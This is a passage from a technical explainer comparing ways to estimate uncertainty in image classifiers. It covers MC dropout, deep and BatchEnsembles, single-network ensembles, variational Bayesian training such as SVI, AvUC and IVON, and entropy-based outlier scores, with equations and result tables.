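The last layer multiplies 2,048 features by 1,000 sets of weights, so running it 128 times takes about 260 million multiplications. That is about 6 percent of the roughly 4 billion in one full pass through the network.

MC dropout takes less compute to train than a deep ensemble but can take more to use. If training goes through ImageNet's 1.3 million images 90 times, and processing an image in training takes as much compute as three forward passes, one training run is equivalent to about 350 million forward passes. The nine extra runs for a 10-member ensemble are then equivalent to about 3.2 billion. Dropout with 128 passes per image uses 118 more than the ensemble, so the ensemble takes less compute overall after about 27 million images. A research test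 on 100,000 images is far below that number, but a busy photo service might reach it quickly.

Gal and Ghahramani note that MC dropout's forward passes can run at the same time, so it need not take longer than a single prediction. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), this may be impossible on limited hardware, where MC dropout is clearly slower. Ensemble members can also run in parallel, but the device has to hold all their weights.

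### How many members or passes are enough

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size on clean ImageNet pictures:

| Members | Error | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

The negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss on test images, so lower is better. On both measures, five ensemble members gave about 88 percent of the improvement that ten gave. Ovadia and colleagues also found that five members gave most of the gain on corrupted images. Going from five members to ten therefore seems a poor use of computing unless small differences matter.

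Each dropout pass adds less than an ensemble member does, because all the passes come from the same trained weights. More passes make the average more precise but don't make the thinned networks more diverse. If the probability of a class has a standard deviation of 0.2 between passes, the average over T passes has a standard error of 0.2/√T, which is 0.063 for 10 passes, 0.037 for 30 and 0.018 for 128. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used as many dropout passes as ensemble members, the ensembles beat MC dropout on both handwritten digits and house numbers.

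Clean and blurred pictures should get the same number of passes. Averaging over more passes tends to flatten the predictive distribution, so for the same picture, an average of 10 passes looks slightly more certain than an average of 128.

### BatchEnsemble

Several methods try to get the benefits of a deep ensemble without training and storing many networks. BatchEnsemble gives all its members one shared weight matrix W per layer, and each member i multiplies it entry by entry by a simple matrix of its own:

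$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

The member learns the vectors r_i and s_i. This is equivalent to rescaling the layer's inputs by s_i and its outputs by r_i. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks store about 1,049,000 weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble stores about 266,000.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested whether these members behave like separate networks. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs with each of five random seeds. Each ensemble had four members, and MC dropout used four forward passes. They tested the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, and on photographs of house numbers as outliers.

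In the table, disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero when all the predictions are the same. AUROC is the fraction of random pairs, each with one outlier and one CIFAR-10 image, in which the outlier gets the higher outlier score. The score here is based on the highest class probability.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | ECE, severity 5 | Disagreement, severity 5 | AUROC, house numbers | Weights | Training time |
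|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 32.3% | – | 0.893 | 11.2 million | 15 min |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 25.1% | 0.088 | 0.884 | 11.2 million | 18 min |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 20.6% | 0.176 | 0.924 | 44.7 million | 75 min |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 30.8% | 0.008 | 0.888 | 11.2 million | 61 min |

BatchEnsemble is very close to the single network on every measure, and its members' predictions barely differ even under the strongest corruption. It also saves little training time, because in this version every member processes every image. Zamyatin and colleagues did not measure how well the methods detect corrupted images. Average prediction entropy was 3.7 to 4.5 times higher on corrupted images than on clean ones for all four methods, but an average doesn't show how well entropy separates individual corrupted images from clean ones.

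In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members gave nearly identical predictions on clean digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, and their weights had a cosine similarity of about 1. The members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially and had quite different weights.

Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a tiny fraction of the weight combinations available to a deep ensemble. The proof is weaker evidence than the experiment, because even that fraction could contain very different functions. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with wider networks and much longer training, so the finding may not hold at larger scale.

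The table may understate what MC dropout can do, because Zamyatin and colleagues trained that network without dropout and turned dropout on only for testing, which they call common practice. Gal and Ghahramani's argument assumes that dropout was on during training, and a network trained without it may respond badly when units are dropped.

### Ensembles built from one trained network

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds an ensemble without any further training by gradient descent. The method adds a random change to the weights of one hidden layer, then refits the next layer so that its outputs on a sample of training pictures stay close to the original ones. If h(x) is the original output of the perturbed layer and h̃(x) the new one, the refit minimises

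$$\sum_{x} \left\| W \tilde{h}(x) + b - \big(W_0 h(x) + b_0\big) \right\|^2 + \lambda \left( \|W - W_0\|^2 + \|b - b_0\|^2 \right)$$

where W₀ and b₀ are the next layer's original weights and biases. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Repeating it with different random changes gives members that agree on familiar pictures. On an unfamiliar picture the correction may no longer cancel the change, and the members can then disagree.

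Quint compared 50 such members with a deep ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10. AUROC was 0.916 for Perturb and Correct and 0.911 for the deep ensemble when the outliers were similar-looking object images. It was 0.951 for Perturb and Correct and 0.946 for the deep ensemble on more distant outliers, such as digits and textures, a difference within the variation between runs. The deep ensemble was more accurate on clean images, classifying 96.6 percent correctly compared with 95.6 percent for Perturb and Correct.

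Building the ensemble took at most about 100 seconds after a single training run of 8,010 seconds, while training five networks would take about 40,000 seconds. The method saves time only in training, because this version still runs 50 members on every image.

The method also worked on ImageNet with a pretrained transformer of 86.6 million weights. Changing only the final block let 20 members share almost all of the computation and process 98 images per second, compared with 100 for the single network. AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.765 on outliers similar to ImageNet images and from 0.860 to 0.879 on more distant ones. A detector that measured how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes scored higher, at 0.788 and 0.926.

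Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, keep the whole trained network fixed and train many small classifiers, called heads, on its final features. Such heads tend to converge on the same function, so their disagreement disappears. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues counter this with a penalty on the heads' internal activations. If Z contains these activations, centred and placed side by side for N pictures and K heads of width D, the penalty is

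$$\Omega = \frac{1}{KD} \left\| \frac{1}{N} Z^{\top} Z - I \right\|_F^2$$

The penalty is zero when all the activations have unit variance and are uncorrelated. In a comparison on five CIFAR-10 classes, the variance between members' predictions was 0.022 for ten separate networks, 0.0093 for ten heads with penalised activations and 0.00005 for heads with penalised weights. Calibration error was 3.5 percent for the separate networks, 9.0 percent for the heads with penalised activations and 13.5 percent for those with penalised weights.

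The extra disagreement did not reliably improve detection. On that small network, the penalised heads reached an AUROC of 0.605 on house numbers, compared with 0.723 for the single network's top probability. On a stronger network, 32 penalised heads reached 0.858 on similar outliers and 0.912 on distant ones, about the same as the 0.859 and 0.909 for the single network's top probability. Like last-layer dropout, the heads can't recover information that the fixed features have lost.

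Both papers use pictures from other datasets as outliers, so their results are only indirect evidence about blur. Perturb and Correct looks more promising because it nearly matched or slightly beat a real deep ensemble, but it would need a test on blurred ImageNet pictures to show that this result carries over to blur.

### Signs of a faulty setup

The simplest check is to compare the members' predictions on a few hundred clean and blurred pictures. If the members give almost identical predictions on both sets, the developer may have given every network the same random seed or loaded one file several times. In Zamyatin and colleagues' working deep ensemble, disagreement was 0.037 on clean pictures and 0.176 at severity 5, and the ensemble was about one percentage point more accurate than a single network on clean pictures. Measuring each member's accuracy separately also helps, because one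 badly trained member can make every averaged prediction look uncertain.

If repeated MC dropout passes give exactly the same prediction for a picture, dropout is off. This is an easy mistake because the usual software switches dropout off when a developer puts a network into evaluation mode. Putting the whole network back into training mode switches dropout on again, but it also makes batch normalisation layers rescale their values by the average and spread of the current batch. A picture's prediction then depends on the other pictures in the batch. If they are all blurred, this could hide part of the shift or exaggerate it. The developer should switch on only the dropout layers, then check that a picture's average prediction is the same in different batches, up to sampling noise.

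A large drop in clean accuracy when dropout is turned on at test time suggests that the dropout rate is too high or that the network was trained without dropout. Perturb and Correct can fail in a similar way when the perturbations are too large. At the perturbation size Quint chose, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was 95.6 percent accurate, but doubling the size cut accuracy to about 35 percent. The members of such an ensemble disagree strongly even on clean images.

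A good detection score doesn't rule out these faults. Krishnan and Tickoo's ordinary single network ranked 93 percent of random pairs of clean and heavily Gaussian-blurred images correctly, and an ensemble of ten identical copies of it would score the same.

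## Training variational Bayesian networks

During training, stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a separate spread for each weight's sampled values, whereas in MC dropout the spread depends on a dropout rate that the developer usually sets by hand.

### The posterior and its stand-in

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior over the weights w after seeing training images x_n with labels y_n:

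$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w)\,\prod_n p(y_n \mid x_n, w)}{\int p(w')\,\prod_n p(y_n \mid x_n, w')\,dw'}$$

Computing the numerator for any one setting of the weights takes a single pass over the training set D. The denominator integrates the same product over every possible setting, and this integral has no known formula for a deep network. Trying only two values for each of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights would take 2 to the power of 25.6 million passes. Some sampling methods avoid the integral, but *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes them as typically requiring too much computation for deep learning.

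Mean-field SVI replaces the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight:

$$q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

This doubles the number of values to learn, to about 51 million for ResNet-50. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the number by writing each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and learning distributions over their entries. An m-by-n layer then needs on the order of r(m + n) values instead of 2mn, where r is the width of the thin matrices.

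The independence assumption also makes q too narrow. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in a Gaussian posterior, the best independent Gaussians have only 44 percent of the correct standard deviation, because wider ones would put too much probability on combinations of weights that are very unlikely under the posterior. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) also notes that mean-field methods often underestimate the posterior's variance. Networks drawn from q may therefore agree more on how to classify a blurred image of a terrier than networks drawn from the true posterior would.

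### The evidence lower bound

The following identity makes it possible to bring q close to the posterior without computing the posterior:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big)$$

The left side, the log evidence, does not depend on q. Raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) therefore lowers the last term, the KL divergence, by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence.

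Training minimises the negative ELBO, the same objective as in the Bayesian argument for dropout. Its first term is the cross-entropy loss averaged over networks drawn from q. It moves the means towards a good fit and shrinks the spread of any weight whose noise hurts the predictions. The second is the KL divergence from q to the prior. If weight i has a Gaussian prior with mean m_i and variance 1, it contributes

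$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - m_i)^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

This is zero when the weight's distribution equals its prior and grows without limit as σ_i approaches zero, so it penalizes collapsing spreads.

To estimate the first term, the software draws weights as mean plus scaled noise:

$$w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \sigma_i = \ln(1 + e^{\rho_i})$$

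With a mean μ of 0.02, a standard deviation σ of 0.01 and a noise draw ε of −1.3, the sampled weight is μ + σε = 0.007. All the randomness is in ε, so backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with μ and ρ. Learning ρ instead of σ keeps the standard deviation positive without constraining the optimiser.

At test time, the developer averages predictions over many samples of the weights. Each sample requires a full forward pass, as in MC dropout.

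### Why ImageNet was hard

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, list several explanations for the slow progress of variational training, including noisy gradients and the lack of a good prior. Sampling the weights adds noise to the gradients beyond the usual randomness of mini-batches. One method, Flipout, reduces this noise by giving each image in a mini-batch its own nearly independent weight perturbation.

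The prior matters because the KL term can far exceed the classification loss. With a prior variance of 1, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes about 4.1 to the KL term even if its mean equals the prior mean. Over 25.6 million weights, the total is about 105 million. A network that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 6.9 per image, or about 8.9 million over the whole training set. Widening the Gaussians can therefore reduce the objective far more than learning to classify can, and the extra noise may be too large for the means to have much effect.

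Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* that developers often give the KL term much less weight in practice. This helps the network fit the data, but q then no longer approximates the posterior of the original model.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Another remedy is to start from a network that already works. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019), in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*, first train an ordinary network and then use its weights both as the prior means and as the starting values of μ. They can set each starting standard deviation to a fixed fraction δ of the weight's size:

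$$\mu_i = w_i^{\text{pre}}, \qquad \sigma_i = \delta\,|w_i^{\text{pre}}|, \qquad p(w_i) = \mathcal{N}(w_i^{\text{pre}}, 1)$$

The table compares accuracy for ordinary training, SVI from a random start and SVI from a pretrained start. The parameter counts are for the variational networks.

| Task | Parameters | Ordinary | SVI, random start | SVI, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in video, 101 classes | 171 million | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |
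| City sounds | 144 million | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 1.7 million | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 0.5 million | 91.1% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.1 million | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

With random initialization, SVI dropped about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and failed almost completely on the two largest networks. Pretrained initialization eliminated the drop in every case.

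Krishnan and Tickoo used the same method to train a variational ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They took the weights from a publicly available pretrained network, set δ to 0.5 and trained for 50 more epochs with a learning rate of 0.001, which they cut tenfold every 30 epochs. At test time they drew 128 sets of weights to match the earlier benchmark, although they got similar results with fewer.

A prior should not depend on the data, so taking its mean from the trained network uses the training set twice. This probably matters little here, because the prior is so wide that it barely constrains the weight means. Moving a weight from 0.02 to zero adds only 0.0002 to the KL term. The benefit of using the trained network probably comes almost entirely from the starting values.

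The final spreads may also depend heavily on the starting spreads, and so on the choice of δ. If the loss divides the KL term by the number of training images, as is usual, that term alone would widen a narrow Gaussian by less than 1 percent over the 50 epochs.

Starting from one trained network also keeps the sampled networks near a single solution, whereas the members of a deep ensemble usually converge to different ones. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses this method, taking its prior means from pretrained vision networks because networks that large are very difficult to train from scratch. Two competing methods in the paper's comparison failed because of numerical explosion.

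### The AvUC loss

The ELBO does not directly reward a network for being uncertain when it is wrong. Krishnan and Tickoo therefore added a loss for accuracy versus uncertainty calibration (AvUC). It sorts each prediction in a mini-batch by whether the label is correct and whether the predictive entropy u_i is above a threshold u_th:

| | Certain (u_i ≤ u_th) | Uncertain (u_i > u_th) |
|---|---|---|
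| Accurate | n_AC | n_AU |
| Inaccurate | n_IC | n_IU |

The AvU ratio is the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain:

$$\mathrm{AvU} = \frac{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}{n_{AC} + n_{AU} + n_{IC} + n_{IU}}$$

Gradient descent cannot maximise this ratio directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves all four counts unchanged. Krishnan and Tickoo replace each count with a sum that varies smoothly with the predictions. If p_i is the probability of the predicted class, the new counts are

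$$n_{AC} = \sum_{i \in AC} p_i\,(1 - \tanh u_i), \qquad n_{AU} = \sum_{i \in AU} p_i \tanh u_i$$

$$n_{IC} = \sum_{i \in IC} (1 - p_i)(1 - \tanh u_i), \qquad n_{IU} = \sum_{i \in IU} (1 - p_i) \tanh u_i$$

The function tanh turns an entropy of zero into 0 and a large entropy into nearly 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the AvU ratio, computed with these smooth counts:

$$L_{\mathrm{AvUC}} = -\ln \mathrm{AvU} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\right)$$

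It is zero only when every accurate prediction is certain and every inaccurate one is uncertain. The total loss adds it to the negative ELBO with a weight β of 3:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(y \mid x, w)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) + 3\,L_{\mathrm{AvUC}}$$

For the first few epochs, the network trains on the ELBO alone. Krishnan and Tickoo then set the threshold halfway between the mean entropy of the accurate predictions and that of the inaccurate ones. They also tried a version that covers many thresholds at once, which gave similar results but took more computation.

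### One mini-batch worked through

Suppose accurate predictions have a mean entropy of 0.5 and inaccurate ones a mean of 1.5, so the threshold is 1.0. A mini-batch contains four pictures:

| Picture | Label | p | u | Group | Smooth count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | right | 0.9 | 0.4 | AC | 0.9 × (1 − 0.380) = 0.558 |
| Teapot | right | 0.6 | 1.2 | AU | 0.6 × 0.834 = 0.500 |
| Boat | wrong | 0.8 | 0.7 | IC | 0.2 × (1 − 0.604) = 0.079 |
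| Spaniel | wrong | 0.4 | 1.6 | IU | 0.6 × 0.922 = 0.553 |

With whole-number counts, the AvU ratio would be 2/4. With the smooth counts, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{AvUC}} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{0.500 + 0.079}{0.558 + 0.553}\right) = 0.420$$

Multiplied by 3, it adds 1.26 to the total loss.

The smooth counts have a weakness: the boat is the only confident mistake, yet it contributes the least. If the network became even more confident in the wrong label, with p = 0.95 and u = 0.25, the boat's count would fall to 0.038 and the loss to 0.395. Krishnan and Tickoo's approximation assumes that p is close to zero for inaccurate predictions, which is false for confident mistakes, the ones that matter most.

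Raising the boat's entropy above the threshold would lower the loss much more. With p = 0.6 and u = 1.1, the boat would move to the inaccurate and uncertain group, and the loss would drop to 0.300. But gradient descent follows local slopes, which don't reflect this jump.

The cross-entropy term limits this effect. If the boat's true class kept the same share of the remaining probability, raising the wrong label's probability from 0.8 to 0.95 would increase the average cross-entropy of the four pictures by about 0.35 and reduce the weighted AvUC loss by only 0.07. The network would therefore still learn to be less confident in the wrong label.

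The tanh function also flattens quickly, reaching 0.995 at an entropy of 3, while the highest possible entropy with 1,000 classes is 6.9. The loss therefore does almost nothing to train the network to distinguish fairly uncertain predictions from extremely uncertain ones.

### AvUTS and the effect on calibration

AvUTS applies the same idea after training. It is a form of temperature scaling that picks the temperature with the lowest AvUC loss instead of the usual maximum-likelihood temperature. The threshold is again halfway between the mean entropies of right and wrong answers, calculated from the unscaled network's predictions.

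Changing the temperature can affect detection as well as calibration. Suppose a classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 for a single class and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others, and gives a second image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes. The entropies are 1.02 for the first image and 0.67 for the second. At a temperature of 0.5, they fall to nearly 0 and 0.62, so the second image looks more like the outlier.

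For ImageNet, Krishnan and Tickoo chose the temperature using 50,000 images drawn at random from the training set. The pretrained network had probably learned from those images, so it may make fewer mistakes on them than on new ones. A separate set of clean images would have been better.

Both methods improved calibration. The table shows ImageNet averages over 16 corruptions at severity 5:

| Method | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
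|---|---|---|
| Single network | 19.4% | 5.23 |
| MC dropout | 15.3% | 5.55 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.8% | 4.60 |
| SVI | 11.9% | 4.87 |
| SVI with AvUTS | 8.0% | 4.86 |
| SVI with AvUC | 5.4% | 4.71 |

SVI with AvUC had the lowest calibration error, but the deep ensemble still gave the correct labels a higher likelihood. The AvUC loss seems to have brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy without making its predictions as informative as the ensemble's.

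The AvUC loss also works without a distribution over weights. It cut an ordinary network's calibration error on CIFAR-10 at severity 5 from 31.5 to 23.2 percent, while AvUTS cut it to 27.7 percent. Some of the benefit of SVI with AvUC may therefore come from the loss alone, so a fair test of SVI would also compare it with an ordinary network trained with the same loss.

### Radial Bayesian networks and last-layer SVI

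In high dimensions, nearly all of a mean-field Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell far from the mean. For a layer with a million weights, almost every sampled weight vector is about 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, so training almost never samples networks close to the mean.

Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid this by sampling the direction and the distance separately:

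$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\varepsilon\|}\, r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Dividing ε by its length gives a direction, and r sets the distance, which is usually less than 2. Farquhar and colleagues found this method less sensitive to its settings than mean-field SVI. It also beat MC dropout and deep ensembles on a medical imaging task.

It did less well in Krishnan and Tickoo's CIFAR-10 tests. Its average calibration error at severity 5 was 21.5 percent, slightly lower than SVI's 23.9 percent but much higher than the 13.7 percent for SVI with AvUC. Its entropy distributions for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers were closer together than those of any of the ten other methods.

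Last-layer SVI puts Gaussian distributions only on the final layer's weights and keeps a single value for each of the others. For ResNet-50, this adds about 2 million standard deviation parameters. Like last-layer dropout, it needs little compute to run but cannot represent uncertainty about the earlier layers' features.

On ImageNet at severity 5, last-layer SVI had a calibration error of 18.7 percent, compared with 19.4 percent for a single network, but its negative log-likelihood was worse, at 6.42 compared with 5.23. But Seligmann and colleagues found that last-layer SVI was much more accurate than other methods when they fine-tuned large language models under distribution shift.

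### IVON

Shen and colleagues showed that variational training can work on ImageNet without a pretrained network. Their optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), also learns a Gaussian for each weight, but it calculates the spread from the curvature of the loss. It estimates the curvature h from the gradient g at the sampled weights:

$$\hat{h} = g \cdot \frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda (h + \delta)}}$$

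Here δ is the weight decay, and λ is usually the number of training images. Near the mean, the gradient is roughly a constant plus h(w − μ). Multiplying by (w − μ)/σ² and averaging over many draws cancels the constant and leaves h. IVON keeps a slow running average of these estimates, with a correction that prevents the average from becoming negative.

Each weight has a Gaussian distribution that is narrow where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. In the ImageNet run, the curvature estimate h started at 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.004. Weight decay limits the standard deviation to about 0.125 even where the loss is completely flat.

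IVON also divides each update of the mean by h + δ, so it takes larger steps where the loss is flat. It needs only one gradient per step, like ordinary training. The table compares it with two standard optimisers, SGD and AdamW, for ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet pictures:

| Training | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 6.6% |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 3.8% |
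| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 3.5% |
| IVON, 64 weight samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 2.2% |

Each method took about 30 hours for 200 epochs on eight A100 graphics processors, or 240 processor-hours. Training five separate networks for a deep ensemble would take about 1,200 processor-hours. The mean weights alone give most of IVON's gain in accuracy, while averaging predictions over sampled weights mainly improves calibration. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to variational training's tendency to find flat regions of the loss.

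The results also weaken the older belief that variational networks must lose accuracy to gain better uncertainty estimates. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, however, a deep ensemble was still more accurate than IVON, at 93.6 percent against 92.7 percent. Averaging five separate IVON runs reached 94.4 percent, so ensembling and variational training work well together.

Shen and colleagues tested outlier detection only with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows AUROC for two sets of outliers. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights saved late in ordinary training, and VOGN is an earlier method related to IVON that took almost twice as long to train.

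| Method | House numbers | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Mean-field SVI | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| MC dropout | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| SWAG | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| VOGN | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| IVON | 0.892 | 0.890 |

IVON improved on mean-field SVI, but SWAG and VOGN performed about as well as IVON. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, IVON made the best predictions when the corruption was mild, but SWAG did notably better than IVON when it was severe. These results give little reason to expect IVON to be the best at detecting heavily blurred ImageNet images.

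*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) includes a harder test, with CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution data and small ImageNet images as outliers. Sampling raised IVON's AUROC slightly, from 0.718 with its mean weights to 0.739, and the paper's own optimiser also scored 0.739. The outliers remained difficult to detect in all three cases.

### Training without a prior

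Some newer work drops the KL term. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) looks for a distribution in which every network fits the training data perfectly, and the optimiser determines which such distribution is reached. In linear models with more weights than training examples, gradient descent converges to the zero-training-loss distribution closest to the starting one.

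This could suit outlier detection because the weight distribution loses its spread along directions that affect the training predictions but keeps it along the others. The sampled networks then agree on sharp photographs but can still disagree on blurred ones. However, the result depends on the starting distribution, so the developer still has to choose that distribution, much like choosing a prior.

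*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) builds the same distinction into its variational distribution, using one set of directions for weight changes that affect predictions on the training data and another for changes that affect only other inputs. Unlike a mean-field Gaussian, this distribution allows correlations between all the weights.

Marusic and colleagues studied how the optimiser's settings affect training without the KL term. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η tends to increase the sharpness of the loss, its largest curvature, until it reaches about 2/η. With M weight samples per step, the limit is roughly

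$$\frac{2}{\eta} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 1/M}$$

Using one sample therefore halves the permitted sharpness, while using many restores the ordinary limit. Flatter solutions often generalise better, and Marusic and colleagues report that a single sample gave better results on both familiar and shifted data. They proved the stability conditions for linear models and smooth losses, then tested the predictions on neural networks.

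Shen and colleagues found the opposite for IVON: more samples during training improved both accuracy and likelihood on CIFAR-10. The two methods differ in several ways, including that IVON uses the samples to estimate curvature and keeps the KL term. A developer should probably start with one sample, which takes the least compute and worked for IVON on ImageNet, and add more only if results on held-out clean images improve.

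### How a failing fit shows itself

The clearest sign that training has failed is a loss of accuracy. A variational network should classify clean images about as well as an ordinary network with the same architecture, as the networks initialized from pretrained weights did above. The video network reached only 2.9 percent accuracy, compared with about 1 percent for random guessing among 101 classes.

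Calibration error can be low even when training fails completely. When Shen and colleagues started IVON's curvature estimate at 0.001 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 9.9 percent, about the same as guessing, but calibration error was 0.3 percent, the lowest of the twelve settings they tried. The negative log-likelihood was 2.303, the same as for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

The cause was probably too much noise at the start of training. With 50,000 training images, that setting gives each weight an initial standard deviation of about 0.13. The best setting, 0.5, gives about 0.006 and reached 92.7 percent accuracy. At a setting of 0.002, accuracy averaged 44 percent but varied greatly between random seeds, so a large difference between repeated runs is another warning sign.

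One can also compare each weight's standard deviation with the absolute value of its mean. At the ratio of 0.5 that Krishnan and Tickoo started from, about 2 percent of draws have the opposite sign from the mean. At a ratio of 10, about 46 percent do, and the mean has little effect. A high ratio for some weights may be harmless, because a large network has many unnecessary weights. But if the ratio is high throughout the network and accuracy is poor, the noise is too large relative to the means.

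Collapsed variances are harder to notice because accuracy stays normal. The sampled networks all give nearly the same prediction, so SVI uses more compute than a single network for almost the same result. Shen and colleagues warn that variances can collapse when λ is too large, while too small a λ makes the spread too wide and training unstable. Marusic and colleagues point out that predictive uncertainty collapses on the training data without a KL term, so a developer should also check how much the sampled networks disagree on unseen images.

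A useful test for collapsed variances is to compare the averaged prediction with the prediction from the mean weights. If the two are almost identical on both clean and blurred images, the variances have probably collapsed. For an 18-layer IVON network on small ImageNet images, averaging cut calibration error from 15.0 to 1.9 percent, so the learned spread clearly mattered. A difference does not guarantee an improvement, since averaging raised the error from 2.0 to 6.0 percent for a smaller 20-layer network on the same images.

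A modest loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. In a test on handwritten digits, Ovadia and colleagues found that SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean images but gave better probabilities than the other methods once the digits were strongly rotated or moved. It was also the least confident method overall. A developer who sees the same pattern on ImageNet should check whether entropy rises more on blurred images than on clean ones, because noise that raises entropy equally on both does not help detection.

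## Turning many predictions into one outlier score

A deep ensemble of five networks produces 5,000 probabilities for one ImageNet picture, and MC dropout with 128 passes produces 128,000. A detector has to reduce these to a single outlier score. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the choice of score as separate from the choice of method, because any score computed from individual predictions works with any method that produces them. The choice of score can matter as much as whether the detector uses one network or five.

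### Predictive entropy and its two parts

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over K classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of ln K when all K classes are equally likely. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose M networks, or M passes through one network, give the predictions p₁ to p_M, and call their average p̄. Predictive entropy is H(p̄): one averages the probabilities, then takes the entropy. Average entropy reverses the order, taking the entropy of each prediction and then the average. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from the individual predictions to p̄:

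$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{m,k} \ln \frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar{p}_k}$$

Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference splits this sum in two. The part with ln p_{m,k} is minus the average entropy. In the other part, averaging p_{m,k} over the networks gives p̄_k, so that part equals H(p̄). Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{MI}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

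The table works this out for three pairs of networks with three classes:

| Predictions | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.857 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) from both | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | 1.096 | 1.089 | 0.007 |

Two networks that confidently choose different classes have the same predictive entropy and top averaged probability (0.475) as two that both split their probability evenly between those classes. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. Average entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

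For an ensemble of M networks, mutual information cannot exceed ln M, which is 0.69 nats for two networks and 1.61 for five. Aldomà and colleagues prove a related limit on predictive entropy. If each class's averaged probability inside the logarithm is replaced with the highest probability that any one network gives that class, the result is at most ln M below predictive entropy. They warn that disagreement can therefore saturate, so that shifts of quite different strength get similar scores.

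### Whether disagreement identifies outliers

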